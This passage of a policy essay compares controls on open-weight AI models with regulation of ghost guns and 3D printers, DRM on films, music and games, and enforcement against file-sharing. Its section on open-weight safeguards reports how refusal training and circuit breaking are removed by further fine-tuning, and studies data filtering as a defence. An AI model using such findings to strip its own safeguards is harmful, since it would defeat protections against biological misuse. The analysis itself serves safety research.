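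Another objection is that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who use models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person produces with a language model, and Rozenshtein concedes that a restriction could violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all. He compares such a restriction to a ban on selling a video game, but notes that most people use models through a company's service and never need the weights. That is true, though a service can disappear overnight, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

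Even if weights are speech, a government could restrict them. In *Corley*, the court upheld a ban on code that counted as speech because the law was aimed at what the code did. A government could offer a similar defence of a rule limited to models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Exempting exchanges between qualified researchers would strengthen that defence and also remove the plaintiffs with the best claim against the rule.

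A licensing system would also have to overcome the objection to prior restraints. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing of model releases if it has proper procedural safeguards. They are much less confident that courts would allow secrecy rules for AI research, because the government would probably have to prove that publishing a paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A developer could then need a license to release a model's weights but not to publish a full account of how it trained the model.

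## Kits, parts and printers: controlling what a gun file needs

Making a gun from a file takes a machine, material and, for most designs, some metal parts. A government can regulate those things without settling whether code is speech. When California's staff built a pistol from a Gatalog design, they printed only the frame and bought the other parts. Federal law treats the frame of a pistol, like the receiver of a rifle, as the firearm, so that part needs a serial number and a background check. Someone who wants to avoid both can print a frame or finish one that a factory has almost completed.

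### The federal rule on kits

For years companies sold kits that contained an almost-finished frame, often called an "80%" frame, and the other parts of a working gun, so buyers didn't need a printer or a gun file. The companies treated the frames as pieces of plastic or metal rather than firearms, so they didn't put serial numbers on them or run background checks on buyers.

In April 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun makers and dealers, adopted a rule to close this gap. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), a staff analysis for state legislators, explains that the rule extended the definition of a firearm to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, and the definition of a frame or receiver to partly complete ones. Companies that make these products must get a licence, add serial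 numbers and check their buyers, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). People may still make guns at home for their own use.

The rule excludes raw material, such as an unformed block of metal or liquid polymer. For anything between raw material and a finished frame, the ATF considers how "readily" someone could complete it. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that the agency weighs eight factors, including time, equipment, expertise and expense. A fixed percentage of completion would have been clearer, but sellers could have sold frames just short of it.

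The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. The majority accepted that an unassembled kit can count as a gun, much as people call a flat-pack table a table. The Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) quotes Justice Gorsuch on the limits of that reasoning: "Few would call a pile of unfinished logs a table." Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the legal status of an unfinished piece of metal could now depend on how its maker marketed it.

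The Court decided only that Congress had given the ATF enough authority to adopt the rule. Defense Distributed, which sells kits and unfinished frames as well as files, went back to a trial court in Texas with the Second Amendment Foundation to challenge the rule on constitutional grounds. On 17 August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled for them. He found the "readily" test so vague that people had to guess whether a part was legal. He also held that the rule violated the Second Amendment, because private gun making was common in early America and the government could not point to a comparable restriction from that time. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but O'Connor said those laws were meant to prevent accidents, whereas the ATF wanted to trace guns and keep them from prohibited people.

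O'Connor blocked enforcement only against Defense Distributed and the foundation's members, and only for some of the company's products. Everyone else must still follow the rule (Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*). But the order also protects people who join the foundation later, so a customer may be able to avoid the rule by joining.

The government, which had defended the rule in court, can appeal. Earlier in 2026, a Justice Department lawyer wrote that the Trump administration had decided to keep the rule's definition of a frame and receiver, according to an email quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*. California and the Giffords Law Center, a gun control group, had sued because they thought the rule was too weak. Four days after O'Connor's decision, the Ninth Circuit held that they had no standing to sue, according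 to Clough (2026), *9th Circ. Tosses Calif. Ghost Gun Suit Over Standing*.

### Ghost gun recoveries before and after the rule

American police told federal authorities that they had recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes in 2017. In 2023 they reported nearly 27,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*. The federal figures do not separate printed guns from kit guns. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, since police had more reason to look for privately made guns once they had become a political issue.

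The ATF adopted the kit rule in 2022. The agency had counted about 45,240 suspected privately made guns from 2016 to 2021, an average of some 7,500 a year, and the 2023 total was more than three times that average. The increase is not encouraging, but the rule could have cut new supply sharply without yet reducing recoveries. Guns last for decades, so a pistol assembled from a kit in 2020 could easily turn up at a crime scene in 2023.

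California's figures look better. Police there recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when ghost guns made up 18.5 per cent of all crime guns. The number fell by 23 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and the last quarter of 2023 had the lowest count since early 2020. These figures count guns recovered by police, not shootings. A "crime gun" in this data may be one used in a crime, suspected of being used in one, or merely possessed illegally.

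It is hard to credit the federal rule with this fall because recoveries peaked in late 2021 and early 2022, before the ATF adopted it. Some sellers may have cut sales in anticipation, but buyers also had a reason to stock up. A 2022 California law also put unfinished frames under roughly the same sales rules as complete guns. Gun violence had surged nationwide too, and California police recovered 30 per cent more crime guns of all kinds in 2021 than in 2019. Ghost gun recoveries could have declined as that surge passed, even without a new law. One check is whether ghost guns also fell as a share of all crime guns.

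Comparing states could help separate these explanations. About a third of states have their own laws on homemade guns, so a researcher could compare recoveries before and after a state's law with recoveries in similar states without one. This method would not isolate the effect of the federal rule, because the rule applied in every state at once.

California alleged more than 11,000 recoveries a year in its suit against the Gatalog, but that figure includes machine-gun conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously while the shooter holds the trigger. It therefore may not contradict the decline in ghost guns, since their number could have fallen while the number of conversion devices rose.

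### Printed guns and conversion devices

Law enforcement officials have said that kit guns are far more common than printed ones, the Los Angeles Times reports. Supporters of printer controls often cite Everytown's finding that recoveries of printed guns in major cities rose by about 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024. That rise was apparently from a low base, since San Francisco police recovered only about 40 guns with printed components in four years.

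Some of this growth may have come from people who turned to printing frames because they could no longer buy a kit without a background check. But printers also became cheaper and designs improved over the same years, so printing would probably have grown anyway.

Conversion devices suit a home printer especially well. Making a whole gun requires a barrel and other metal parts, but someone who already owns a factory-made pistol can print a small plastic device and attach it. *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* reports that police in Sunbury, Pennsylvania, found nearly two dozen printed devices, and that the ATF has warned about them since at least 2024. In Santa Clara County, California, investigators found 35 conversion devices in the home of a man on probation for domestic violence, with a printer running in a closet. Federal law already bans unregistered conversion devices, and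 a rule on unfinished frames does not stop anyone from printing the devices.

Printed guns could do more harm in countries where ordinary guns are scarce, because criminals there may have no easy way to get another gun. Police in the West Midlands of England arrested six people after finding a printed gun in a raid. In Brazil, federal police arrested an engineering student whom they described as a major designer and distributor of printed guns. The student's network used encrypted services and cryptocurrency. These cases show that people make printed guns outside the United States and that police can sometimes find an anonymous designer, but they don't show how many printed guns are in circulation.

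### Controlling machines and plastic

California already bars everyone except licensed gun manufacturers from buying computer-controlled mills or printers whose sole or primary function is making firearms. Sellers of these machines can be fairly sure that their customers want to make guns. Defense Distributed's Ghost Gunner mill, for example, costs about $3,250 and comes programmed to complete several assault-style weapons.

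Sellers of ordinary printers and plastic usually have no reason to suspect that a buyer will make a gun. According to California's complaint against the Gatalog, a suitable home printer costs about $200, and a spool of plastic filament, the material the printer melts and lays down, costs $20 to $30.

San Diego County is nonetheless trying to hold a filament company responsible. On 5 October 2026 it sued Polymaker, one of the world's largest filament manufacturers. California regulates any article marketed to become a gun's frame, and the county argues that Polymaker's marketing made its filament such an article. *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the complaint relies heavily on the company having sponsored, and later hired, a YouTube host who is also a gun enthusiast. The county acknowledges that filament itself is legal.

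If the county wins, other suppliers may stop advertising to people who print guns. They would still sell the same plastic to everyone else, and someone printing guns could buy it without saying why. New York and California have therefore turned to the printers themselves, with laws that would require them to block attempts to print a gun.

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

Printing an object starts with a digital model of its shape. A program called a slicer divides the model into thin horizontal layers and turns them into instructions for the printer. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, follows those instructions to lay down plastic. The manufacturer could put a check for gun parts in the slicer, which has the complete shape, or in the firmware, which has only the instructions for building it. A check in the slicer works only if the printer rejects jobs prepared with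 any other program.

The simplest check would compare each print job with a library of known gun designs and reject close matches. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* explains that a user could evade this check by changing a design's dimensions or printing one part as several pieces to join later. A more flexible program would judge from an object's shape and structure whether it resembled a gun part. This could catch some altered designs, but tubes, brackets and levers can also look like gun parts. For example, an S-shaped wall hook may resemble an auto sear, one kind of conversion device.

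The designer of such a program has to decide how closely an object must resemble a gun part before the program rejects it. A looser standard catches more altered gun parts but also stops more harmless objects. Because very few people print guns, most rejected jobs could be harmless even if the error rate is low. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in a state run a million print jobs, 100 of them for gun parts. A program that catches 90 per cent of the gun parts and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of everything else would stop 90 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects.

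A representative of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, called the technology mature and ready for this use, according to the Associated Press. Its success at finding similar shapes does not show how well it would detect designs that people deliberately alter to evade it. Staff of the California Senate's public safety committee could not find any performance standard for detecting gun designs.

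### New York's and California's printer laws

New York acted first when its governor signed the requirement as part of the state budget on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The legal definition of a printer in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) also includes machines that cut an object into shape from a digital file. The law therefore covers many computer-controlled mills, which can make metal gun parts.

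The technology must check every file and block any job that would produce a gun or an illegal part, such as an unfinished frame or a conversion device. A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. If the group decides that the technology is not feasible, the state need not issue rules until the group decides that it is.

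The state may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer makers and software developers. The state must try to prevent leaks, because a complete, well-organised collection of working designs would be useful to the people the library is meant to stop.

Starting a year after the state issues its rules, nobody may sell or deliver a printer in New York without the blocking technology. If each stage takes the full time allowed, the ban will start in about 2029. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) exempts buyers who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, if the attorney general approves the purchase.

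California's governor signed AB 2047 on 26 September 2026. The June version would have set fixed deadlines, with a sales ban from December 2029, required standards for acceptable error rates, and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. The legislature removed all of these provisions in August.

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards for industry. Starting by 1 July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements. The sales ban begins a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking, and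 the ban may never take effect.

ASTM had no standard of this kind when the legislature amended the bill, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. In June, however, legislative staff had information that ASTM would publish one in 2028. On that schedule, the ban could begin as late as 2031. The bill exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and it does not require owners to change existing printers.

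### The arguments over printer mandates

Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, argues that the state should stop guns from being made because existing bans take effect too late. It cites recent arrests, including that of a San Jose teenager who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom. The California Police Chiefs Association also wants to prevent illegal production before anyone can use the guns in a crime.

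Their case is strongest for inexperienced users. A teenager who downloads a popular design and sends it unchanged to a new printer might give up when the printer refuses it. The June version of the bill reflected this more modest aim by not allowing the standards to require perfect detection.

Opponents doubt that the barrier would last. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told legislators that one person with very little skill could alter a design until the software no longer recognised it, then share the altered file with everyone else. People could also modify a printer or build one from common components. The California Rifle & Pistol Association adds that criminals could buy a printer in another state. They could also use an older printer. The number of printers worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million.

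The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement. An industry body may find it easier to support a requirement it expects to have little effect.

Opponents also object to the burden on lawful users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that mandatory blocking would harm competition, free expression and privacy (EFF, 2026). The coalition argues that printers lack the computing power to compare each job with a large library, so users would have to send their designs to the manufacturer's servers. A company might not want a printer maker to receive its unreleased designs. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes a critic who points out that nobody requires table saws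 to scan wood for weapon shapes.

Printers have many lawful uses, including making toys, prosthetic limbs and aircraft parts. *From Ukraine's War Effort to U.S. Restrictions* describes volunteers in more than 20 countries who print trench periscopes and drone parts for Ukraine. A mandate could still be justified, but even a small rate of wrongful refusals would affect many people who have nothing to do with guns.

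A gun kit is much easier to control. It has essentially one purpose and comes from an identifiable seller, who can check the buyer without inspecting anyone's files. Similarly, if a dangerous AI model needed scarce, specialised equipment, a government could license the sellers or require them to vet their customers. If the model ran on an ordinary computer, a hardware rule would have to make the computer distinguish forbidden uses from lawful ones, as New York and California now hope printers can.

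## Copy protection on films, music and games

Film studios and record companies were trying to make home equipment enforce rules on files long before New York and California turned to printers. They used DRM (digital rights management), a technical lock that limits how a customer can copy or use a purchased file. The seller scrambles the film, song or game and supplies it with a licence that might allow the customer to play it on three devices or use it for an hour. Software or a chip in the device unscrambles the file only as the licence allows.

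Ordinary encryption protects a message from outsiders who do not have the key, whereas DRM has to limit what customers do with a file they must be able to open. A player needs both the scrambled film and the key to show it, so both are in the customer's home. The manufacturer can hide the key, but a skilled and patient owner may find it, or may copy the film after the player has unscrambled it.

### DVD encryption and DeCSS

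The studios protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Licensed manufacturers received secret keys to build into their players, and each disc carried its own key in a form that any licensed player could unlock. Someone who copied the scrambled files to a computer without licensed player software could not watch them.

In 1999 programmers worked out how DVD players unlocked discs and released DeCSS, a program that did the same and saved the film as an ordinary file. People could use it without understanding the encryption. The studios could not easily fix the system, because new discs had to work on the players people already owned.

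*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, reports that the code spread around the world on websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. It also notes that DVDs had sold far better than the industry had hoped. Those sales do not show that the lock worked, because films were very large files for the internet connections of the time, which made even an unlocked film inconvenient to pirate, and renting one cost only a few dollars.

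### The law against breaking locks

American law banned tools like DeCSS a year before DeCSS appeared. In 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, Congress added an anti-circumvention law, Section 1201, to the US copyright act. Its two main prohibitions are on breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and on making or supplying tools designed mainly to break such locks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain users from the ban on breaking locks, but those exemptions do not allow anyone to supply the tools.

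The studios used the second prohibition in *Corley*, where the court upheld a ban on posting DeCSS even though it considered the code speech. They did not have to prove that anyone had used the program to pirate a film, which made the law much easier to enforce against a known publisher. But enforcement did not retrieve the copies that others had already made. The law probably did more to keep copying software out of shops, since companies that sell it have money to lose.

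In 2007 the organisation that licensed the encryption for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs sent legal demands to websites that displayed a key for unlocking the films. Someone had published the key, which was just a short string of digits and letters. Digg, a site where users shared and ranked links, began deleting posts that contained it, but users reposted it in such numbers that Digg soon stopped, and the attempt to hide the key made it famous. The organisation could change the keys for later discs, but not for discs already sold.

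### Why one unlocked copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues explained why such failures were likely to recur. They used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from peer-to-peer networks to discs passed between friends. Their argument starts from three assumptions:

- Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
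- Fast connections link these people to one another.

The first assumption means that a lock has to stop every customer. If it stops all but one of a million buyers, that one can unlock the film and share the copy, and the others can watch it without breaking the lock themselves. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) summarised this as "break once, infringe anywhere".

Both an unlocked film and the method used to unlock it can spread. Biddle and colleagues considered a system weak if someone who broke one copy could use the same knowledge to break all the others, and CSS was their main example. In a stronger system, breaking one player or program would not help with breaking the next.

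How much this matters depends on how well people can share files. The engineers argued that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if everyone could get any file instantly. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, even a weak lock would work well, because an unlocked copy would not travel far. Most real situations are somewhere in between, and a lock may be worth having in those cases if copies spread slowly. The paper gave no measurements of how fast copies spread, and its authors called for studies of this.

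Biddle and colleagues were more dismissive of a proposal that resembles the printer laws, in which studios would embed an invisible mark in each film and the law would require players to look for it and refuse unauthorised copies. They expected people to strip out the marks or extract the secret key that the detectors would share. Manufacturers could put a new detector in new players once the old one had been defeated, but customers expect to keep a player for years. Customers would also prefer a player without a detector, so manufacturers would have no reason to include one unless the law required it.

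Biddle and colleagues ended their paper by advising sellers to compete with piracy on price and convenience. A stronger lock can make the legal product less attractive, because it restricts the person who paid for the song while a pirated copy plays on any device. They thought a vendor would probably earn more by selling unlocked files.

### Music sales after the labels dropped DRM

Economists could later test that advice when the record companies stopped using DRM. The four major labels had required it on the songs they sold online. EMI removed it from its whole catalogue in 2007, and Sony, Universal and Warner finished doing so in 2009. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, the economist Laurina Zhang (2014) used the gap between these dates as a natural experiment. She collected monthly sales from 1992 to 2011 for 5,864 albums by 634 artists across all four companies.

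Her method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group's sales with the change in another's. Suppose, with invented figures, that digital sales of EMI's albums rose by 25 per cent after the company dropped DRM, while sales of similar albums from the other labels rose by 15 per cent over the same months. She would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the removal of DRM, since the growth of online shopping should have affected both groups.

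Zhang estimated that removing DRM increased digital sales by 10 per cent. Sales of less popular albums rose by 30 per cent, while sales of the top sellers did not rise. Her explanation is that sharing helps people discover music they would not otherwise hear. Radio had already introduced most listeners to the hits.

Zhang tested this explanation on artists who had released albums through both EMI and another major label. Sales of these artists' less popular albums on other labels also rose, even though those albums were still locked. If buyers simply valued a song more without the lock, only the EMI albums should have benefited. The result fits her theory that people discovered an artist through the unlocked music and then bought more.

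The study's main weakness is that for two years EMI alone had made the change, so anything else that helped its sales in that period could inflate the 10 per cent estimate. Zhang found no sign that EMI's album sales were already rising relative to other companies' before 2007. Her finding about less popular albums is more reliable because it comes from comparing albums within EMI's own catalogue.

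The result shows that DRM on music downloads reduced the labels' sales, but it doesn't show that all copy protection does. The same songs were sold on CDs, which people could easily copy to a computer, so DRM on the downloads did little to keep the music from circulating. Copy protection might be worth more on a product that the seller releases only in protected form.

### Why twelve weeks of protection can pay for a game

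PC games are such a product, and they are easier to protect than films. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that protecting a film requires keeping a secret, whereas protecting a program only requires stopping people from tampering with it. Developers can spread checks throughout a game's code, and someone must find and disable them before an unlicensed copy will run. The engineers noted that people had nonetheless broken every such system in use by 2002.

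Denuvo, the best-known copy protection for PC games, first appeared in 2014. For years, people had to analyse each game separately to remove it, which could take months. Removing it from one game did not immediately make the others copyable, so Denuvo came close to the stronger kind of protection Biddle and colleagues had described.

The economist William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied how much this delay was worth. He examined 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to Heise's *Games*. Some lost their protection quickly and others kept it for months, and neither price nor user ratings explained the difference. According to TechSpot, Volckmann therefore treated when each game lost its protection as largely random and used this timing to estimate how piracy affected revenue.

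Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that games that lost their protection soon after release earned about 20 per cent less in total on average. The loss was smaller the longer the protection held, and averaged close to zero if it held for twelve weeks. Across all the games, Volckmann calculated that Denuvo had protected about 15 per cent of revenue.

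A game earns most of its money soon after release, so even temporary copy protection can be worth buying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a publisher expects a game to earn $10 million and pays $300,000 for protection. At Volckmann's average loss of 20%, an immediate break would cost the publisher $2 million. Protection that holds for twelve weeks saves nearly all of that, even if everyone can download a pirated copy afterwards, because few sales are left to lose.

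Volckmann concluded that publishers had little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, because many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix already remove it from games some months after launch, according to TechSpot. His estimate depends on the timing of cracks being random. If people who crack games concentrate on the most awaited ones, those games may differ from the others in ways that price and ratings do not capture. The figures also leave out what publishers pay for Denuvo.

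His data end in 2022, and Denuvo has since become much weaker. In early 2026 pirates developed a method of feeding Denuvo false information instead of removing it, and one version could be adapted to many games. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that an unlicensed copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within hours of the game's release. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* found that every known Denuvo-protected PC game had been broken. *Хакери вперше "зламали" всі ігри з сумнозвісним Denuvo, але є нюанс* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, dates this to 27 April.

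People still have some reason to avoid the method, because it requires them to turn off important security features on their own computers. Irdeto, Denuvo's owner, promised an update to block it. But protection that lasts a few hours saves very little of a game's launch revenue. Volckmann's estimate of what Denuvo could earn publishers applies to games that stayed uncracked for longer, and publishers should expect less from it now.

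In September 2026 Denuvo also sued a person known as Voices38 over tools that remove its protection from 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). After Irdeto asked a court to help it identify Voices38, a separate group, DenuvOwO, which had released many of the new bypasses, announced it was stopping. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, links the two events. If he is right, a legal threat against one person deterred others whom Irdeto had not sued. This could help protect new games, because someone has to do more work to break each new version of the protection, but copies already unlocked will stay unlocked.

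### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Like a film studio, the developer of an open-weight model wants to restrict what people do with a file that runs on their own machines. The most common safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

James Zhang describes how OpenAI examined this risk before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In tamper-resistance tests, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI concluded that the release could make new biological capabilities available, but published the weights anyway. A developer deciding whether to release weights has to judge the model by what it could do without its refusals.

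Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a model safe even when someone trains it further. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever a dangerous subject comes up, so it cannot produce a coherent answer even if it no longer refuses. Other researchers have repeatedly undone such safeguards within several hundred steps of further training, and sometimes a few dozen. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a small batch of examples.

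Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using an unfiltered collection of text for one and versions without material related to biological weapons for others.

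Their filter first looked for words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

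The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless to publish. They had to discard many questions because the answers were guessable. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about the same on general knowledge and reasoning.

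O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't give them the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that adapted a model for innocent purposes could therefore remove circuit breaking accidentally.

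### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is like putting a lock on a DVD, because the developer still ships the dangerous knowledge along with the restraint. Further training can remove the restraint without teaching the model the subject. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more like selling the disc without the film. Someone who wants the model to have the knowledge must supply it, which takes good training material as well as computing power.

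The training text may be harder to obtain than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. But the creators of the study's dataset and tests reported spending over $200,000 on them, and text with genuinely dangerous details might be even harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of that text a determined group would need.

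Filtering has the same problem that Biddle and colleagues described, because it makes the first success harder but not the copying that follows. It could still delay the spread, though a delay may be worth less for a dangerous capability than for a game that sells mostly in its first weeks.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the summary with the question. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and access to the text. This is a serious limit for models that can search the web, though a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help.

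Filtering training data appears to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and that those facts come from a small share of its training documents, but that it needs no special knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. By that reasoning, hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because a model that has learned to write and repair ordinary software already has much of the skill needed to attack software.

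The experiments also used small models that were less capable than other open models of their size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological threats. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on questions they were meant to fail.

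## Suing file-sharing services and their users, and offering legal alternatives

Once someone has unlocked a song or film, other people still need a way to find and download the copy. Record companies and film studios sued the services that made this easy, then their users, and later internet providers. More slowly, they also began to offer their work online in forms that could compete with free copies.

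### Napster, Grokster and Megaupload

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. It ran a central index of which users had which songs, but stored no music itself. Revenue from recorded music halved in the ten years after Napster's launch, as Danaher and Smith note in *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014), though piracy may not account for all of the fall.

American courts can hold one party liable for another's copyright infringement on two main theories. In the early 2000s, most courts took contributory infringement to mean knowing about the copying and materially helping with it. Vicarious liability meant profiting from copying that the defendant could have stopped. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that Napster was probably liable on both theories, and the service closed that year.

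Grokster ran no central index. Its users' computers searched one another directly, so the company could say it did not know what anyone was copying. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against it on the theory of inducement, which makes a company liable if it actively encourages people to use its product for infringement. By then a newer peer-to-peer method, BitTorrent, was making it practical to share files as large as films.

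Many film pirates later moved to cyberlockers, companies that store users' files online and give them links to share. Megaupload was one of the largest, and reportedly carried 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic at one point. In January 2012 American prosecutors criminally charged the company, alleging that it had paid people to upload popular files and that 90 per cent of its 66.6 million registered users had never stored anything there. Megaupload was not an American company, but it leased servers in the United States. Police raided premises in eight countries and arrested Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, in New Zealand.

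The arrests also alarmed Megaupload's competitors. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) reports that many of these services shut down or limited what they offered. Fileserve, for example, began letting users download only files they had uploaded themselves, which made it useless for piracy.

### Film revenue after Megaupload closed

Megaupload went offline everywhere at once, so no country could serve as a control group. Danaher and Smith compared countries by how much people had used it. In December 2011 nearly 17 per cent of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2 per cent in the United States. If the closure increased legal sales, sales should have done better afterwards in Spain than in countries like the United States.

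Danaher and Smith used weekly figures from three major studios for digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. Sales fell in nearly all of these countries after Megaupload closed, as they do every January when Christmas is over, but they fell less where more people had used the site. The researchers extended this pattern to an imaginary country with no Megaupload users to estimate what would have happened without the closure. They concluded that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over 18 weeks. The same comparison a year later, when no site had closed, showed no such pattern.

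The gain was real but small for the industry as a whole. Digital purchases, rentals and subscriptions made up only 7 per cent of the world's spending on films in 2012. An 8.5 per cent increase in that spending equals about 0.6 per cent of the total, or more if the closure also increased sales of DVDs or cinema tickets.

Peukert and colleagues compared cinema takings in 14 countries for films that had been available through Megaupload and films that had not. They used archived pages from a site that listed pirated films to sort the 308 films into these two groups. On average, the films that had been on Megaupload did worse after it closed, though this estimate is very imprecise. Films that opened on many screens gained, while those that opened on few lost.

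They suggest word of mouth as the explanation. Small films, which lack a blockbuster's advertising budget, depend on viewers telling their friends about them, and some of those viewers may have watched a pirated copy. Laurina Zhang's finding that less popular albums gained most when the record labels dropped DRM fits this account. The size of the effect is much less certain. Fewer than 6 per cent of the weekly figures came from after the closure, and the estimated gain for widely released films, relative to mid-sized ones, could be anything from 47 to 843 per cent.

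### How kino.to's users found other sites

Seven months before the raid on Megaupload, German police had closed kino.to, a streaming site with links to about 21,000 films. A court later sent six of its managers to prison, for up to four and a half years. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) studied the effect of the shutdown using records of every web page that 20,000 people visited in 2011. A quarter of them lived in Germany. The rest lived in France, Italy and Britain, where almost nobody used kino.to, so they served as the control group.

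Before the closure, kino.to received 79 per cent of German visits to pirate streaming sites. Afterwards, Germans' visits to such sites fell by 4.5 per cent compared with the control group. That average includes the 83 per cent of Germans in the sample who had never used kino.to. Its former users cut their visits by about 27 per cent, still far less than one would expect from the loss of their main source. Most switched to other sites. Within six months an existing competitor and a new site each had about a third of the market and 17 smaller sites shared the rest, so the authorities would have had to close several sites to achieve what one raid had done in June.

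The closure also publicized piracy. Germans who had never used kino.to but read news articles about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 per cent. The effect came mainly from articles that named other sites or suggested viewers had no reason to fear prosecution. People who choose to read about a pirate site may already be curious about piracy, so the articles may not have caused all the increase.

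Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that Germans turned to legal sources. Germans did not visit cinema websites, online video services or Amazon's DVD pages more often. One reason may be that Europeans could not yet subscribe to a flat-rate service such as Netflix.

This result is less favourable to enforcement than Danaher and Smith's, perhaps because the two sites worked differently. Megaupload stored the films, so closing it made its copies unavailable. Kino.to mostly linked to films on other companies' servers, and those films stayed online, where other sites could link to them. The studies also used different measures, with Danaher and Smith using the studios' revenue and Aguiar and colleagues using only visits to websites.

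### Suing and warning individual users

From 2003 to 2008 the American record industry also sued people who shared music. It could not sue everyone, so it relied on publicity to frighten the rest. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2006 study which found that these suits reduced the amount of pirated music on offer but left a substantial amount available.

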